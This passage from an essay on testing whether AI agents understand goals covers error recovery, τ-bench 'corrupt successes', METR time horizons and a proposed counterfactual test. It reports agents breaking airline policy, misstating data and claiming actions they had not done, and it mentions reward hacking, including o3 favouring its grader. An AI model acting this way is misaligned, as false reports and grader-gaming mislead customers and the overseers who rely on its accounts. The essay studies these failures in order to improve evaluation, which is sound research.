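Rezaeian and colleagues illustrate recovery from an error with a request to remove a contact from a phone. The agent first calls the removal tool with the contact's phone number, but the tool requires an internal identifier, so the system rejects the call. The agent then searches for the contact by phone number, gets the identifier and removes the contact.

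One could take the recovery as better evidence of planning than a run without errors. The agent's first attempt failed, and it found another way to the same result, which is what Soares means by an AI that behaves as though it wants something. An agent that was just repeating a familiar sequence would have had no next step after the error, or would have repeated the failed call. The agent that recovered must have used the result of the first call, and its second call made sense only as preparation for the third.

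But the same recovery could be trial and error. An error message such as "no contact with this identifier" makes it almost obvious what to look for, and looking up identifiers is one of the most common steps in programming. An agent could get through many tasks by trying a call, reading the error message and fixing the problem it describes. This would require knowing a lot about error messages but very little about what the user wants. Trial and error could account for most of the 138 recoveries by Llama-4, which completed only 27% of the same tasks when it chose one step at a time.

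An invalid call doesn't necessarily show poor understanding. If the system rejects a bad call without changing anything, trying it can be an easy way to find out what works, as people often do with unfamiliar software. The experiment doesn't distinguish agents that guess because they have no better idea from agents that guess because guessing is harmless.

A better test is an error whose easiest repair leads away from the goal. Suppose the flight agent tries to book the 370-dollar Friday seat, and the reply is:

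```
error: flight full
next available: Saturday 08:30, 370 dollars
```

An agent that just fixes calls until one works will offer Saturday. An agent that uses the customer's condition will look for another Friday flight that costs at most 100 dollars extra in total, and will offer the refund if there is none. Both agents recover from the error in that their next calls succeed, but only the second returns to what the customer asked for.

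The number of attempts also helps show whether an agent used the information in an error message. An agent that makes one well-chosen call after reading the error probably did, while one that tries five flight numbers in a row probably didn't. The experimenter can also penalize rejected calls, for example by having the system lock the booking after two of them. An agent that was guessing only because there was no penalty should then start looking things up first, but one that has no other method will keep guessing and lock the booking.

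A more basic problem with using recovery as evidence is that an agent can respond to an error only if the system reports one. When the flight agent cancels too early, the system replies that the cancellation succeeded, so nothing prompts the agent to reconsider. To avoid that mistake, the agent has to check the call against the goal before making it.

### Successes that broke the rules

Even a run with only valid calls and the right final database can include things the airline wouldn't accept. Cao and colleagues call such a run a corrupt success, and they looked for them in the τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. They judged, among other things, whether

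- the agent's actions followed the policy;
- its statements about the policy were true;
- it had really done what it said it had done;
- the prices, dates and other data it gave came from the tools' results;
- it respected the user's stated preferences;
- it answered the user's direct questions.

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and the domain. When Cao and colleagues counted only successes without violations, pass^4 fell to between 2% and 24%, and the models' ranking changed.

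They also read 131 of the corrupt successes themselves. GPT-5's violations were spread over several types, while 78% of Kimi's involved breaking or misstating the policy, and most of Mistral's involved misreporting policies or data.

GPT-5 judged these checks and was also one of the three models tested, which could bias the comparison between models in either direction. The judge had the policy, the reference solution and the full transcript, so its task was easier than the agent's, but the exact percentages still depend on how strictly it interpreted the rules.

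Most of these violations are weak evidence about whether the agent understood the customer's goal. If the flight agent finds the 85-dollar option, gets the customer's consent and makes the change, it has understood the request, even if it then misquotes the baggage allowance. An agent that waives a fee against the policy may have done so because it understood what the customer wanted. These agents failed to meet the operator's goal, which includes following the policy and telling customers the truth.

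The check on stated preferences is closer to the customer's goal. If a customer asks for an aisle seat and the agent books a window seat, a database comparison that records only the flight will miss the mistake. A change made without the customer's explicit yes is harder to classify. The agent may have correctly inferred from the first message that the customer would agree, but the rule requiring a yes protects customers when such an inference is wrong.

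### When the task itself is wrong

A failure may also come from a flaw in the test. In their manual review, Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks whose definitions left out legitimate ways to handle the request, and tasks whose scoring signals contradicted each other. They also found accidental successes caused by the simulated customer's behavior.

A simulated customer could help an agent pass despite skipping a step. Suppose the customer should accept a refund only if a Friday flight costs more than 100 dollars extra, and the agent offers a refund without checking the fares. A real customer might accept, trusting that the agent had checked. A simulated customer with the whole task in its instructions might instead reply that a Friday flight should be available for 85 dollars. The agent would then book the seat and pass, even though the customer supplied the fare that the agent hadn't checked.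 A simulated customer could also make a good run fail by agreeing to something it was instructed to refuse.

Faulty tasks matter more as agents get better. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks have wrong reference answers, an agent with a true success rate of 50% loses a few points, and its ranking hardly changes. For the best agents, most of the remaining failures may come from those tasks. An agent that answers every task correctly scores 95%, and one that scores higher has probably learned something about the test's mistakes. Repeating the tasks doesn't help, because a wrong reference answer fails a correct agent every time, which lowers pass^k just as a consistent misunderstanding would.

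METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives broken tasks as one reason for not reporting the tasks that models complete 99% of the time. Broken tasks would affect a 99% threshold much more than the 50% threshold METR usually reports.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. Length here means how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model runs. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do the tasks, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

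*p* = σ(β · (ln *h* − ln *t*))

where σ is the function that turns a number into a probability, β sets how steeply success falls with length, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, in METR's original results, the best models' time horizon, or the length of task they could complete, was doubling every four months. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

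A model may always succeed on some tasks at its 50% horizon and always fail on others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern in customer service tasks.

Time horizon measurements are somewhat uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about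 equally hard for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and human time is only a rough guide to how much planning a task requires.

These results do support a conclusion about planning, because of what METR counts as a long task. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have tried. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them separately. Nobody can write out the right sequence of actions for a task like debugging beforehand, so an agent that completes many such tasks has to choose its actions in light of earlier results and keep pursuing the same goal. This is good evidence that the agent understands a goal, in the sense of choosing actions for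 their consequences, and much better evidence than the long list of independent measurements that Garigipati and colleagues used.

Finishing the task is weaker evidence about which goal the agent serves. A program scores most of METR's tasks, and an agent may aim to satisfy the program, much as o3 came to favour its grader during training. METR uses language models and keywords to search the runs for reward hacks, and several people review the suspicious runs. This makes the successes more trustworthy, but it can't detect an agent that aims to satisfy the grader and does so by completing the task legitimately. In earlier work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it scored their output as a whole instead of with automatic tests.

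The gap remains on tasks that call for judgement. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

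One explanation is that models understand goals well when a test spells them out and poorly when they have to work out what would be useful to someone. But lack of skill would have the same effect, just as a consultant may understand that a client wants a useful test and still design a useless one. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could ask the models to rank several finished designs by how useful they would be to METR. A model that ranked them as the researchers do would understand what was wanted, even if it couldn't produce a useful design itself.

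### A test of whether the plan follows the goal

A test of understanding would compare several runs that differ in one relevant fact. The experimenter could copy the record up to the point where the flight agent has just looked up the booking, make one change for each run, and let a separate copy of the agent continue. The cheapest Friday seat costs 370 dollars in every version.

| Version | What changes | How the plan should change |
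|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Search, ask, change the flight |
| Irrelevant news | The customer gives a new email address for the receipt | Same bookings as in the original |
| New goal | The customer now needs to travel on Thursday, with the same limit | Search Thursday instead of Friday |
| Useless step | The booking record already lists the Friday flight with a guaranteed price | Skip the search |
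| Missing tool | The tool for changing flights is gone, but the agent can sell new tickets | Buy the Friday ticket, then cancel the old booking |
| No way through | The tool for changing flights is gone, and the agent can't sell tickets | Leave the booking alone and tell the customer |

The second version is a control. Without it, an agent that made a new plan after every message would look better than it is.

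The new goal is the easiest change to notice because the customer announces it. An agent can handle it by following the latest message, so success here is the weakest evidence of planning. The useless step is harder to notice because nobody tells the agent to skip it. An agent could also check the price again as a sensible precaution, so the experimenter should give each search a small drawback, such as a delay that the customer has asked to avoid.

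When the tool for changing flights is missing, the agent has to build a different plan from the remaining tools. It should buy the new ticket before cancelling the old one, in case another customer takes the Friday seat in between. The experimenter can arrange for the seat to be taken in some runs.

The last version tests whether the agent understands the word "otherwise". The customer asked for a refund if Friday was too expensive. Friday is affordable, but the agent can't book it. An agent that treats "otherwise" as "if the change doesn't work" will cancel the booking, while one that understands the condition will see that the customer didn't ask for a cancellation in this case. An agent that explains the situation and asks whether the customer wants a refund anyway should also count as correct.

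Scoring should not depend on one reference sequence. The experimenter can write each version as a formal planning problem and, after each call, have a conventional planner compute whether the goal is still within reach. Three things are worth recording for each run:

- whether the agent made the change to its plan that the new fact required;
- whether any call put an achievable goal out of reach, even if the system accepted the call;
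- whether the run ended as it should, including what the agent told the customer.

The agent should get credit for a set of versions only if it handles all six correctly. An agent that always searches, asks and then tries to change the flight would pass the first two versions, or 33%, but get no credit for the set. An agent that handled each version correctly 90% of the time, independently, would pass about 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the sets. The calculation is the same as for pass^k, but the facts vary between tries, so a fixed routine can't score well.

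The experimenter should also give fresh copies of the agent the changed facts from the beginning. If a fresh copy also fails, the agent probably lacks a skill that the version requires. If the fresh copy succeeds and the interrupted copy continues its old plan, the agent can plan for the goal but doesn't always change a plan it has already started when the goal requires it. Rezaeian and colleagues' executor, which did worse after a message that its plan had passed a check, may have had this problem.

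The operator's instructions must not list the right response to each change, or the test would measure how well the agent follows a procedure. The designers would also need to keep inventing new requests, tools and obstacles, because an agent trained on these six versions could learn the procedure of buying before cancelling, just as it had learned to search before changing a flight.
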